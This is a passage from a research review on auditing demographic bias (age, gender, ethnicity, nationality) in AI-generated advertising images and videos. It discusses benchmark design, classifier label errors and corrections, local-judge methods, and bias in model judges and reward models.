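GenAd-Bench divides its 400 prompts evenly among four age brackets (18–24, 25–34, 35–50 and 50+). The youngest bracket covers seven years and the oldest covers 41 if it runs to age 90, so each year of age gets about 14 prompts in the youngest bracket and two or three in the oldest. The 35–50 and 50+ brackets both include age 50. *Co-Director* labels everyone in the 50+ bracket "Seniors", although many 52-year-olds will work for more than another decade.

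Suppose a generator is given 100 prompts for someone aged 50+ and shows a 52-year-old each time. All 100 results would match the requested age without showing anyone of retirement age. CreativeX, which counts women as older from age 60, would find no older women among them.

A wide bracket can also hide how portrayals change with age. If half of the 50+ prompts produce 55-year-olds, 80% of whom are physically active, and the other half produce 75-year-olds, 20% of whom are active, the bracket as a whole is 50% active. An auditor comparing this with a figure of 60% for people in their thirties would report a gap of ten percentage points, even though the gap for 75-year-olds is 40 points.

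Prompts with exact ages at regular steps, such as 55, 65, 75 and 85, avoid both problems. They also mean that the language model planning the advertisement doesn't have to choose an age. In the published storylines, Gemini tended to choose an age near the middle of a bracket, but 50+ has no middle, so 52 and 78 are equally valid.

### Reading an age from a generated face

Novikov, Vranka and colleagues (2025), in *Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?*, used exact ages. Their 12,960 prompts asked for a selfie of a man or woman of a stated nationality and one of 30 ages from 10 to 78. Three generators made a picture from each prompt, and two age-estimation programs, MiVOLO-D1 and JAM, estimated the person's age. The table shows the average distance in years between the estimate and the age in the prompt:

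| Generator | MiVOLO-D1 | JAM |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL Epic Realism | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 5.3 | 4.7 |

Errors of this size matter much more in a narrow bracket than in a wide one. Assume that the estimates scatter around the requested age with a standard deviation of five years, which is typical of these results, and don't lean in either direction. The program would then place the following share of people in the correct GenAd-Bench bracket:

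| Bracket | Requested age | Share placed in the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 21.5 | 52% |
| 25–34 | 30 | 68% |
| 35–50 | 43 | 89% |
| 50+ | 70 | almost 100% |

A generator that depicts every age equally well would appear to fail half of the prompts for young adults and none of those for older people. Yet the errors can be largest in the widest bracket. With Epic Realism and JAM, the average error reached 7.7 years for people in their seventies, but about 98% of seventy-year-olds would still count as 50+. For FLUX.1-dev, however, JAM's errors were larger for people aged 40 to 59 than for those in their seventies. An auditor can avoid the effect of bracket width by reporting the average error in years for each requested age, with a plus or minus sign to show whether people look too old or too young.

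Novikov and colleagues treat the age in the prompt as the true age, so their figures combine two kinds of error. If a program estimates that a "seventy-year-old" is 62, either the generator made the person look too young or the program misjudged the age. To separate the two, researchers could test the program on photographs of people whose ages they know, and have human raters guess the ages of the generated people without seeing the prompts.

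*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* includes the first of these checks. Its classifier, FairFace, chose the correct age group for 73% of real faces across three photo collections. When it disagreed with the prompt about the age of a generated face, it usually chose a neighbouring group, and it did comparatively well on people over 60. This gives some support for using it to count older people, but doesn't show whether it can tell a 65-year-old from an 80-year-old.

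The errors also differed by gender and region. On average, JAM estimated FLUX.1-dev's men to be 2.2 years older than requested and its women 0.7 years older. It estimated Epic Realism's Asian people to be 2.6 years younger than requested and its African people about two years younger, but it often overestimated the ages of North Americans. A prompt for a 51-year-old Asian woman could therefore produce an image classed as under 50 more easily than a prompt for a North American woman of the same age.

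### What older people do in the pictures

When a prompt leaves age open, most generators overwhelmingly show young adults, so auditors who want to study older people usually have to request them. Osinga, Jintaganon and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in an artificial intelligence image-generator’s depictions of healthy aging and Alzheimer’s*, made 528 pictures each with DALL·E 3 and Midjourney 6. Some prompts asked for a portrait of an "older" or "elderly" person, man or woman, some for a person with dementia, and some for a plain "person", "man" or "woman". Four researchers labelled the pictures without knowing which prompt had produced them. For DALL·E 3, they found:

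| | Older or elderly | Age not stated |
|---|---|---|
| Happy expression | 37% | 12% |
| Negative expression | 5% | 3% |
| Recognisably indoors | 50% | 7% |
| Recognisably sitting | 46% | 5% |

These percentages are approximate because the published counts don't match the planned number of pictures per group. For the last row, the researchers labelled the posture in every picture as either sitting or impossible to tell, so nobody of any age was recognisably standing. The row therefore doesn't confirm the stereotype of the old person in a chair, since the prompts for older people may simply have produced more pictures in which the posture was visible. The result for setting is stronger. Where the setting was clear, 86% of the older people were indoors, compared with 60% of the others, although the second figure comes from only 20 pictures.

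None of the 1,056 pictures contained a walking stick, a walker or a hearing aid, even when the prompt mentioned dementia. The pictures avoided a common sign of frailty, but they also left out devices that many older people use. Midjourney never showed older people recognisably seated, and the settings of its pictures did not differ significantly between the groups, so DALL·E 3's tendency to show older people as cheerful and indoors is not shared by every generator.

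The comparison would be clearer if the second group of prompts had asked for a "young person", because "an older person" differs from "a person" both in age and in mentioning age. The mention alone may affect the output, since the SODA audit of products found that even adding "for White people" changed a design.

Earlier evidence is weaker. For *Recapitulation of Ageism in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images*, Martens, Virgin and colleagues (2025) gave DALL·E 2 the same 31 prompts about old age in 2022 and 2023. White people appeared about five times as often as people of other races in both years. They write in the discussion that negative emotions predominated, but their results show no significant difference in how often positive, neutral and negative expressions appeared. Men outnumbered women by about 1.2 to 1, but the prompts that named a gender specified men 2.4 times as often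 as women.

Images can show older people as happy and still treat them unfairly. *Generative AI in aging societies* warns that AI systems may show only a narrow range of later life. A set of images in which every older person is a smiling grandmother on a sofa would be an example. To detect this, an auditor can measure how much activities, settings and clothes vary among older people and compare that with the variety among younger people.

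The emotion named in a prompt can also affect the age of the people shown. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, prompts for sad, angry, fearful or disgusted people shifted the output towards middle-aged men, while prompts for happy people shifted it towards younger faces. Many advertisements start with a problem, such as a stain or a sore back, and end with relief. If the pattern found in portraits also holds in these scenes, a generator could show an older man with the problem and a younger person with the solution, even though the advertiser never mentioned age.

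A script can introduce age stereotypes, which a video generator would reproduce if it followed the script. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026) analysed stories written by language models about topics such as saving money. When the prompt did not state an age, most of the stories were about younger adults. Stories about older adults often dealt with loss, the past and staying independent, while younger characters formed relationships and explored opportunities.

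### Older women and older men

Older women appear less often than older men in generated pictures of people at work. In *The Digital Mirror*, 15.6% of the women and 29.8% of the men showed signs of ageing. The sample also had more than twice as many men as women, so it included about 30 older women and 122 older men. Only one of the older women came from DALL·E 3, and the rest from Ideogram. Ideogram's older women rarely had grey hair, and they wore visible make-up, earrings and necklaces more often than its younger women did.

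Differences in occupation may explain part of this, but in the images Chakraborty and colleagues studied, women also looked younger than men in the same job. In three of the four generators, the age gap tended to be wider in better-paid occupations, such as lawyer, doctor and executive. An advertisement for a bank or a law firm could therefore make women look less experienced than men even if their roles were equally senior.

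This age gap is hard to remove. Chakraborty and colleagues tested a correction that uses the average of the "man" and "woman" versions during the first steps of generation, then switches to the requested gender. It removed 79% to 97% of the gap in posture, gaze, activity and objects, but only 29% to 40% of the age gap. The layout of a picture forms early, but the researchers think correcting age requires changing the later steps.

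Stating an age in the prompt may be a simpler way to reduce the age gap between men and women. In the AI-generated selfies that Novikov and colleagues studied, men looked only 1.5 years older than women of the same requested age with FLUX.1-dev, and 0.8 years older with Stable Diffusion 3.5. Chakraborty and colleagues, whose prompts did not mention age, found average gaps of 1.8 to 9.1 years. The two studies used different scenes and age estimators, so a direct test would have to compare the same job prompts with and without a stated age.

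Age also interacts with ethnicity. *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* examined pictures from Adobe Firefly, Midjourney and two other commercial generators, and found that White patients were more often elderly than Asian, Black or Latino patients. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* divided people into 24 combinations of age, gender and race. Seven of the eight rarest combinations were older people, and each of the eight made up less than 0.1% of the output on average. A benchmark that tested old age mainly with Europeans, and other regions mainly with young adults, would miss these gaps.

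### Place, nationality and ethnicity

A prompt can name a place, such as Marrakech, or a nationality, such as Moroccan. An observer may also infer an ethnicity from a person's face. Auditors need to record place, nationality and perceived ethnicity separately because they often don't match. The audience for Grault-Heel, the high-heeled shoe, is in Ibiza, but many partygoers there are visitors from other countries. A police officer in Brussels may be a Belgian whose grandparents came from Morocco or Congo.

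GenAd-Bench prompts state a location but not a nationality or ethnicity. If an auditor runs a race classifier on the videos and counts only White officers as correct for Brussels, the test contains a stereotype about who is Belgian. Global reference distributions can have the same flaw. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* estimates the world's racial mix by assigning most countries to a single group (European countries to White, for example), with exceptions such as the United States and Canada.

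Faces are also poor evidence of nationality. In the same study, 19 human raters correctly identified White, Black and Asian faces 89% to 97% of the time, but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. They could not have reliably told a Mexican actor from a Lebanese one by face alone.

The study tested four Chinese generators with English and Chinese prompts to see whether a local generator, prompted in the local language, depicts local people. With English prompts, most of them overrepresented White people, as the Western generators did. Chinese prompts increased the share of White faces for three of the four. For the fourth, Kolors, the change of language affected gender instead. Women made up 46.2% of the people it depicted from English prompts and 0.3% from Chinese ones, although the Chinese prompts did not mention gender. An audit that uses only English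 prompts could therefore approve a generator that almost never depicts women for advertisers who prompt it in Chinese.

### Three kinds of geographic test

In the first method, local people judge AI-generated pictures of ordinary things. Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) recruited 540 people in 27 countries for *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well pictures of things such as a house reflected their surroundings. When the prompt did not name a country, the pictures best matched the United States, followed by India. Adding the country's name raised the average score by 1.44 points for DALL·E 2 and 0.75 for Stable Diffusion, but many countries still scored low.

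The second method checks pictures against a list of known stereotypes. *ViSAGe* (Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) covered 135 nationalities. The researchers took an existing collection of written stereotypes and kept those that a picture can show, such as a sombrero, leaving out those it can't easily show, such as being attractive. The stereotyped attributes were three times as likely as other attributes to appear in pictures of the nationality concerned. The researchers also found that the default picture of a nationality resembled a deliberately stereotyped version, especially for countries in the Global South. This method gives clear results for each stereotype on the list but can't find any that the list lacks.

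The third method is to request images of many nationalities in the same everyday scene and count a visible feature. Alsudais (2025), in *Analyzing How Text-to-Image Models Represent Nationalities in Everyday Tasks*, did this for 208 nationalities and two scenes. In one scene, most people wore traditional clothing, even where it was impractical for the task. The pattern was strongest for the Middle East, North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa. A language model in the system rewrote the prompts before the images were generated, and the rewritten prompts often contained the word "traditional", so at least part of the stereotype may have come from that model.

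Even a count of traditional clothing has to be compared with how often people in each country wear it. Many men in Oman wear a long robe to work, so a high share there may be accurate, but the same share for Kenya or Lebanon would be an exaggeration.

### When does a local detail become a cliché?

A picture can contain accurate local details, clichés, or no local details at all, and these categories can overlap. The Eiffel Tower is an accurate detail in one advertisement set in Paris, but it becomes a cliché if the generator includes it in 48 of 50. A plain fitted kitchen looks generic, but it can also be accurate, because millions of people in Paris and Marrakech have one.

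GenAd-Bench's rubric rewards cues such as "dappled Marrakech sunlight" and penalises generic surroundings. An advertisement for washing-up liquid set in a typical Marrakech kitchen could therefore score lower on Demographic Alignment than one with lanterns, carved arches and a heap of spices. The rubric has no criterion for whether residents would recognise their daily lives in the advertisement.

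The published storylines suggest how a system adapts to such a standard. Co-Director's Moscow advertisement has freezing rain, grey slush and the Bolshoi Theatre. The one for Panama City mentions 91-degree heat, and the one for the Gold Coast mentions 82% humidity. Each detail is believable, and some suit the product, since a sports shirt should cope with sweat. But the set would be stereotyped, even if recognisable, if every Moscow video had slush and every Panama City video had sweltering heat. GenAd-Bench covers 183 locations in 400 prompts, or about two prompts per location, which is too few to reveal such repetition.

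The human ratings don't settle the question either, because *Co-Director* does not report where the raters came from. A rater who has never been to Marrakech can only judge whether a video matches an outsider's idea of the city.

### CulGen adds national symbols on purpose

*The Face of Persuasion* makes the conflict measurable. Besides auditing gender and race, Aghazadeh and Kovashka built CulGen, a version of the generator Stable Diffusion 3 that adapts an advertisement to a country. It works in three stages:

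1. In the early steps of generation, CulGen follows only the prompt, which contains the advertisement's message.
2. In the middle steps, it adds a list of cultural elements. A model called InternVL extracts them from three existing advertisements that target the country, and GPT-4o contributes an object that represents the country.
3. In the late steps, it also uses one of the three advertisements as a visual reference.

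The existing advertisements come from PittAd, where 78% of advertisements target four English-speaking countries (the paper misprints this as 0.78%). InternVL assigned only 2,620 images to 88 other countries, about 30 each on average. It predicted the countries mainly from language and addresses, and its first prediction was right 72% of the time in a human check. For many countries, CulGen therefore draws on only a few advertisements, some of which target a different country.

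The researchers tested 100 advertising messages for each of five countries: China, France, Mexico, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. A program called VQA-score estimated how well each picture matched the message and, separately, the name of the country. Both scores run from 0 to 1:

| Method | Message | Country | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| PixArt | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
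| AuraFlow | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| CulGen | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| CulGen, cultural elements from the start | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| CulGen, cultural elements only late | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

CulGen scores 0.18 points higher for the country than the generator it builds on, but 0.09 lower for the message. Adding cultural elements from the start shows this trade-off most clearly, because the country dominates and the message suffers badly. Adding them only late keeps the message intact and gives almost the same average as the final method. Which version is better depends on how much an advertiser values a recognisable country, which the simple average does not reflect.

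The country score can't distinguish a recognizable portrayal of a country from a caricature. The paper's examples of successful adaptation include the Eiffel Tower for France, dragons in red and yellow for China, and a crescent for the United Arab Emirates. Each symbol can raise the score by making the country easier to identify. One of the two messages in these examples advertises beer. A crescent, which is widely associated with Islam, would make a beer advertisement look more Emirati and could offend many Muslims, but the score includes no penalty for that offense.

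In the human study, annotators saw two pictures and chose the one that better targeted people from a given country and fitted the message. The study used 25 prompts and covered France, China, India and the United Arab Emirates. Of the four annotators, one was from China, one from India and two from the Middle East. None came from France, although one was familiar with European culture. They preferred CulGen's pictures, which is useful evidence that these look more specific to a country. But the annotators had no way to object that both pictures were clichés, and one or two people can't represent the opinions of a country.

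Aghazadeh and Kovashka write that it is important "to not over-exaggerate cultural symbolism" and plan to ask people from the target countries which uses of symbols are welcome.

### What to ask local judges

Local judges can separate recognition from caricature if they answer more than one question. Suppose a company advertises washing-up liquid in Mexico City. Researchers show the pictures to Mexicans and to people abroad without naming the country. Everyone guesses where the scene is, and the Mexicans also say whether they might see such a kitchen on an ordinary day. Invented results for three kinds of picture could look like this:

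| Kitchen | Foreigners who name Mexico | Mexicans who name Mexico | Mexicans who find it ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large refillable water bottle, familiar local packaging | 10% | 80% | 90% |
| Plain white kitchen | 2% | 5% | 85% |
| Cactus, sombrero and bright bunting | 98% | 95% | 5% |

A test of whether the country is recognisable would rank the sombrero kitchen first, but the third question reveals the problem. The gap between foreigners' and Mexicans' answers is also useful, since details that only locals notice are unlikely to be international clichés.

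Researchers can compare generated advertisements with real ones from the same country. If Mexicans identify their country in 40% of real Mexican advertisements and 95% of generated ones, the generator exaggerates local cues by 55 percentage points. Researchers should also show each judge many pictures generated for the same place, because a judge can't tell from one picture of the Eiffel Tower whether the generator overuses it.

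The choice of judges affects the result. Someone from Chennai may not recognise a street in Punjab, and a wealthy resident of Mexico City may find a poor neighbourhood's kitchen unfamiliar. Using several judges of different ages, incomes and home towns would show whether a detail is ordinary for most people or only for some. Five local judges for each of GenAd-Bench's 183 locations would require 915 people. With 200 people, researchers could recruit 20 judges in each of ten cities and generate enough pictures per city to see which details recur.

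## Who labels the people in the images, and how often are the labels wrong?

Gupta and Brown used DeepFace to label each of their 8,000 pictures "Man" or "Woman", and reported that 76.4% of the people in them were men. Other auditors use a multimodal language model or human coders. All of these methods make mistakes, and an audit can reach the wrong conclusion if the mistakes affect one group more than another.

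### Face classifiers

A face classifier finds a face in a picture, crops it out and passes the crop to a neural network trained on labelled photographs. The crop includes little of the hair and almost none of the clothes. Labelling costs very little, so an auditor can process tens of thousands of pictures in a day.

Accuracy varies widely between classifiers. The table shows how often four of them gave the gender that the prompt had requested, in tests by *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, by Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, and by Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*:

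| Test pictures | DeepFace | InsightFace | FairFace | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 pictures from eight generators | 81.3% | 77.5% | 99.2% | – |
| 1,832 faces from group pictures | 92.7% | – | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Women, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51.1% | 80.9% | 96.8% | – |
| Men, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 99.6% | 87.5% | 98.9% | – |

DeepFace labelled almost half of the women generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 as men. A second classifier, FairFace, recognised 96.8% of the same faces as women, so most of the errors came from DeepFace rather than from the generator drawing men when the prompt asked for women. DeepFace did worst on Black women, recognising only 32.5% of them as women. It also failed to recognise about a quarter of all women generated by the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5.

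A classifier's accuracy also depends on the test pictures. CLIP, a general model that matches pictures to text, identified race correctly for 95.3% of the faces in the group pictures. But *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) found that CLIP identified race poorly, though it was excellent at identifying gender.

Labelling software can also miss people whose faces are hidden. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, several generators given the word "fearful" drew people with both hands over their face. The software found no face in 29.1% of the fearful portraits from the generator Wan2.1, compared with 1.8% of its neutral ones. The team replaced these pictures with new ones, so its results describe only people whose faces are visible. Advertisements often show people whose faces are hidden, such as a cyclist seen from behind or a person bent over a bathtub. If women's faces are hidden more often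 than men's, discarding such pictures lowers the measured share of women.

Gupta and Brown set DeepFace to return a label even when it finds no face. They report that every picture had a detectable face, but with this setting DeepFace would also have labeled a firefighter seen from behind.

Pictures of groups also need a rule for whom to count. If one man gives a presentation to three women, 75% of the people are women but the main character is a man. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön requested groups of two to four people of the same race and gender, so they knew the right label for every face. They kept only pictures in which the software found the requested number of faces. Their high accuracy figures therefore don't cover people the software misses, such as those at the back of a crowd.

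### Model judges and human coders

A model judge can use the whole picture, including hair, clothes and build. It costs more per picture than a face classifier, but the same request can also cover the person's role, posture and surroundings. Contreras used a judge to label each person as a man or not, and a human rater gave the same answer on 135 of 140 pictures. Most of the disagreements were over unclear cases, such as an obscured face, where the human was readier to infer a gender. Because the judge had only two answers, it may have counted some unclear people as "not a man", which would make the reported share of men slightly too low.

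Some auditors check one model's labels against another's. Park, An and colleagues report agreement rates of 82% and 91% for two alternative models that labelled gender, ethnicity, age and appearance. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models trained on similar pictures can make the same mistakes.

Labels can also become circular when the judge sees the whole image. If a figure of unclear gender holds a mop, the judge may label it a woman because of the mop. The audit results then show women doing the mopping, but the stereotype came from the judge. Human coders can make the same mistake. An auditor can test for it by cropping out the mop and asking for a new label.

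Human coders are still the natural standard for perceived gender, since it is defined by what people perceive. Their main disadvantage is that they are slow. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, 19 volunteer raters each labelled the race of 300 faces in about 15 minutes, or three seconds per face. At that speed, having three coders label every image would take a total of 20 hours for Gupta and Brown's 8,000 pictures and about 5,700 hours for the 2.29 million everyday scenes that Girrbach and colleagues analysed. Judging a person's role or posture takes longer. People also agree less on broad questions. GenAd-Bench's raters, for example, agreed less on whether a video suited its audience.

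For large audits, a sensible compromise is to have a classifier label everything and have people check a sample to estimate how much to correct the total.

### Correcting a percentage for label errors

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 pictures of one person each, and 300 of the people look like women to human observers. A classifier recognises 85% of the women and labels 2% of the men as women. It finds 255 of the 300 women and adds 14 of the 700 men, so it reports 269 women, or 26.9% instead of 30%. In general:

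reported share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Here p is the true share of women, s is the share of women whom the classifier recognises, and f is the share of men whom it labels as women. Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (reported share − f) / (s − f) = (0.269 − 0.02) / (0.85 − 0.02) = 0.30

The two kinds of error partly cancel out, because missed women lower the reported share of women and mislabelled men raise it. With these error rates, they cancel completely when about 12% of the people are women. Below that, the classifier overestimates the share of women. If 5% of the mechanics in a generator's images were women, the classifier would estimate about 6%, even though it mislabels women far more often than men.

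*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) bases its correction method on the same equation. To test the method, the researchers paid people to label about 9,000 faces from each of two older generators and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. In one test, a gender classifier with about 97% accuracy gave a gender share that was off by 4.98% of its true value, or about three percentage points if the true share is 60%. The correction reduced the error to 0.62%. Earlier papers had reported fairness improvements of 0.32% to 2.35%, so label errors could have been larger than those improvements.

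The correction divides by s − f, here 0.83, which makes the random margin of error 1.2 times as wide. For a classifier that recognises only half of the women, the margin roughly doubles. The error rates must also be measured on images like those in the audit, because DeepFace's results differ so much between generators.

Auditors can avoid borrowing error rates by having people check a random sample of the audit's own pictures from each label. In the example, the checkers would find that 94.8% of the pictures labelled "woman" and 6.2% of those labelled "man" look like women. The corrected share of women is then 0.269 × 0.948 + 0.731 × 0.062, which is again 30%.

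### Errors that create or hide a bias

If a generator depicted equal numbers of men and women, and DeepFace made the same errors that Doh and colleagues found for Stable Diffusion 2.1, DeepFace would label only 26% of the people as women. An auditor using those labels would wrongly conclude that the generator was strongly biased towards men.

Labelling errors can also create a false gender difference between scenes. In images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, DeepFace correctly labelled 68.7% of women when the prompt described them as happy, but only 11.3% when it described them as unhappy. At those rates, if an advertisement moved from unhappy people in stained shirts to happy people in clean ones, DeepFace would report about 6% women in the first scene and 34% in the second, even if half the people in both were women. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* also reports that prompts with negative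 emotions produce more men, but its result is more reliable because it used FairFace, which correctly labelled at least 97% of women for every emotion in its tests.

Labelling errors can also hide a real gap. Suppose women make up 40% of the people in a generator's office scenes and 60% in its cleaning scenes. A classifier correctly labels 90% of the women in the office scenes, where they face the camera, but only 60% of those in the cleaning scenes, because they look down at the floor. If it never mislabels a man, the measured share of women is 36% in both kinds of scene, and the 20-percentage-point gap disappears. To correct for this, an auditor needs a separate error rate for each kind of scene.

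### What 48 correct labels out of 50 can establish

Gupta and Brown applied DeepFace to images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 as well, and it labelled 77.3% of the people as men. If DeepFace made errors at the rates Doh and colleagues found, the true share would be only about 56%. Those rates may not apply, because Doh and colleagues cropped their pictures to the face, while many of Gupta and Brown's show people at work.

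One of the two authors checked a random sample of 50 pictures from all the generators and agreed with DeepFace on 48. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the true agreement rate is wide, from roughly 87% to 99%. Only one person reviewed the pictures, so the check can't measure how often two people would have disagreed.

Label errors are very unlikely to explain the overall majority of men, as Gupta and Brown argue. If DeepFace had missed half of the women in every version, the reviewer should have found about 11 errors instead of two. The comparison between versions is less certain, because only about 12 of the 50 pictures would have come from version 2.1. Missing half of the women there would produce about three errors, which is compatible with the two that the reviewer found.

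Overall agreement can also be high when the classifier does poorly on the smaller group. If the sample resembled the whole collection, DeepFace labelled about 12 of the 50 people as women. If both errors were women it labelled as men, it recognised 12 of 14 women, or 86%, with an interval of about 60% to 96%. Contreras's 135 matches out of 140 give a narrower interval for overall agreement, 92% to 98%, but he also had only one rater. A stronger check would use several hundred pictures, with equal numbers labelled as men and women from each generator, and at least two coders who know neither the prompt nor the classifier's label.

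### Is it acceptable to label gender by appearance?

Some scholars object to labeling people's gender even when the labels are accurate. Os Keyes argued in 2018 that a trans-inclusive system for defining people's gender without their consent is "a contradiction in terms". Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker showed in 2019 that facial analysis systems reduce gender to how a person looks. Gautam and colleagues consider predicting gender from names unacceptable for real people and worrying even for invented ones, because it reinforces popular assumptions about names and identity.

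Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, accept much of this criticism but distinguish legitimacy from validity. A prediction is legitimate if it deserves any authority, and valid if it measures what the researcher wants to measure. They call a prediction illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, and conclude that every gender prediction does so to some degree. If an oppressive state sorted people accurately in order to mistreat them, its labels would be valid but illegitimate.

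They argue that labels of perceived gender can be valid because some discrimination depends on how others see a person. A man who harasses women in the street reacts to appearance, so he may also harass a nonbinary person he takes for a woman. Such labels can help measure what the writer Julia Serano calls traditional sexism, which places men and masculinity above women and femininity. The labels are unsuitable for measuring what she calls oppositional sexism, which targets people who depart from gender norms, including transgender and nonbinary people.

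Dong and Wang also argue against dismissing all predicted labels as invalid. In 2013, a US financial regulator used estimates of borrowers' race to detect disparities in car loans, and opponents of regulation attacked the estimates as bad statistics. If researchers rejected every such estimate, discrimination would go undetected wherever nobody collects the real data. Dong and Wang are equally critical of researchers who acknowledge the harm to transgender people in a footnote and then continue as before. They would allow predicted labels only where no reasonable alternative offers the same benefit, and only for statements about whole groups.

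They also advise auditors to add up a classifier's probabilities instead of its final labels. If it gives each of ten people a 60% probability of being a woman, counting the labels gives ten women, while adding the probabilities gives six. Six is the better estimate if observers would see about 60% of such people as women. Auditors should also check which clues a model uses, since Meister and colleagues could predict gender from background colours even after removing the person from the picture.

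Labelling gender is easiest to justify when the people in the images are generated. A generated person has no gender beyond the one viewers perceive, so nobody is misgendered. Perceived gender is also what viewers of an advertisement respond to. Dong and Wang still see some harm, because the labels reinforce the idea that gender is visible and binary.

An audit cannot establish that nonbinary people make up 0% or 5% of a generator's output, because being nonbinary is an identity that cannot be determined from appearance. DeepFace and FairFace assign everyone to one of two genders, and adding a third label would not solve the problem. Dong and Wang criticise a film study for using the label "androgynous" both for scenes with several genders and for cases in which the model was unsure. *The Face of Persuasion* reports that GPT-4o labelled a significant number of people as non-binary, but it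 could judge only by appearance.

Auditors can measure how often observers find a person's gender unclear, which labels limited to male and female hide. This would at least show whether a generator ever departs from conventional masculine and feminine looks. Auditors can also request pictures of nonbinary people and ask nonbinary judges whether the results are narrow or insulting. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* similarly recommends audits that involve nonbinary communities and says better classifiers are unlikely to help.

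### When the judge prefers some people to others

Model judges also decide which advertisement is better, and bias in their choices can affect what the public sees. In *The Face of Persuasion*, Aghazadeh and Kovashka used GPT-4.1 to create an advertisement from a message, then changed the main person's race or gender while trying to keep everything else the same. Three model judges compared two versions at a time, reasoned step by step and chose the more persuasive one.

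The race test had six groups: Asian, Black, Indian, Latino, Middle Eastern and White. An unbiased judge would give each group 16.7% of the wins. The White version received 27.4% of GPT-4o's wins, while no other group received more than 15.7%. This is a stronger preference than it may seem, because even a version that won every comparison could receive only a third of all wins. If each version met the other five equally often, 27.4% means that the White version won 82% of its comparisons:

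| Judge | White share of all wins | Implied win rate of White version | Man chosen | Woman chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 82% | 33.0% | 55.2% |
| QwenVL-2.5 | 22.0% | 66% | 59.8% | 40.2% |
| InternVL-2.5 | 18.5% | 55% | 42.6% | 57.2% |

All three judges favoured White people. QwenVL also favoured men, while the other two favoured women. For cars, QwenVL chose the man in 63% of comparisons, and InternVL chose the woman in 67%. The judges also used stereotypes in their written reasons, often choosing women for their elegance and men for strength and reliability.

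The editing may have changed more than race, for instance by giving the White woman a more expensive-looking dress. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because judges who saw the same pictures differed so much. Aghazadeh and Kovashka also conclude that language models that read only a description of the picture are less biased towards White people. The figures behind this conclusion are doubtful, because they add up to between 70% and 82% per model and five of them appear under two different models.

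Suppose a production pipeline makes two versions of every advertisement, one with a White person and one with someone from another group, and GPT-4o picks the better one to publish. At a win rate of 82%, White people would appear in 82 of 100 published advertisements, although the generator had produced equal numbers. If QwenVL replaced GPT-4o, the published advertisements would show mostly men instead of mostly women, even with the same generator. If the judge only scores advertisements for a benchmark, a system can rank higher just because it depicts more White people. The judges in this experiment are now old, so Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-6 Sol, which score newer advertising benchmarks, need separate tests.

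### Bias in automatic quality scores

Many pipelines use a reward model, a smaller program that gives a picture one score for its quality or its match with the prompt. Developers use these scores to filter training pictures, adjust generators and select the best of several outputs. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested widely used reward models on sets of pictures that differ mainly in the person's race or gender. Two models, HPS and ImageReward, generally scored pictures of White people highest. When prompts named occupations, scores also correlated with women's share of the real workforce, so a picture could score higher if the person's gender matched the majority in that job.

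VQAScore ranked White people above Black people for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones. Aghazadeh and Kovashka evaluated CulGen with this kind of score, so some of CulGen's results for different countries could reflect who appears in the advertisement as well as how well it fits.

Abdel Magid and colleagues then tested the effect of optimising pictures for a higher score. They started with pictures of people from known groups and prompts that named no group, then repeatedly adjusted the generator's starting noise to raise the score. With HPS or ImageReward, more than 80% of the pictures of Black people were labelled White after the adjustments. With ImageReward, over 39% of the pictures of women became pictures of men. In a separate test, using the reward model PickScore increased the share of sexualised or otherwise unsafe pictures by 19 percentage points for women and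 7 for men. Adjusting the noise step by step optimises for the score much more strongly than choosing among four finished pictures, so ordinary selection should have smaller effects.

A judge's answers can also depend on the viewer it is told to represent. In *AesBiasBench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted that women, younger people and less educated people were more likely to react to a picture with fear. Such assumptions could affect AdCreation-Bench, where the judge has to answer as a typical buyer.

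*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) notes that few studies directly test multimodal judges for bias of any kind. An advertiser can test a judge by showing it matched advertisements with different groups, in both orders, and counting how often each group wins. If the judge favors one group, the advertiser can fix the mix of people in advance and let the judge choose only between versions that show the same group. The judge can then still reject bad pictures without affecting who appears in the campaign.

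## What does video add to the measurement?

Suppose a 12-second advertisement for the floor cleaner shows a woman mopping a kitchen. A man comes in, picks up the bottle and tells the viewer why it works, and the last shot shows the bottle alone. A still from this video could show the woman cleaning, but not that the man does all the talking, or that she is on screen for more than ten seconds and he for three.

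An auditor takes 16 evenly spaced frames, one for every 0.75 seconds. The woman is alone in ten of them, both people are in four, and two show only the bottle. The result depends on what the auditor counts:

| What the auditor counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Most frequent gender across the frames | a woman |
| Every gender that appears | one woman, one man |
| Screen time | woman 10.5 seconds, man 3 seconds |
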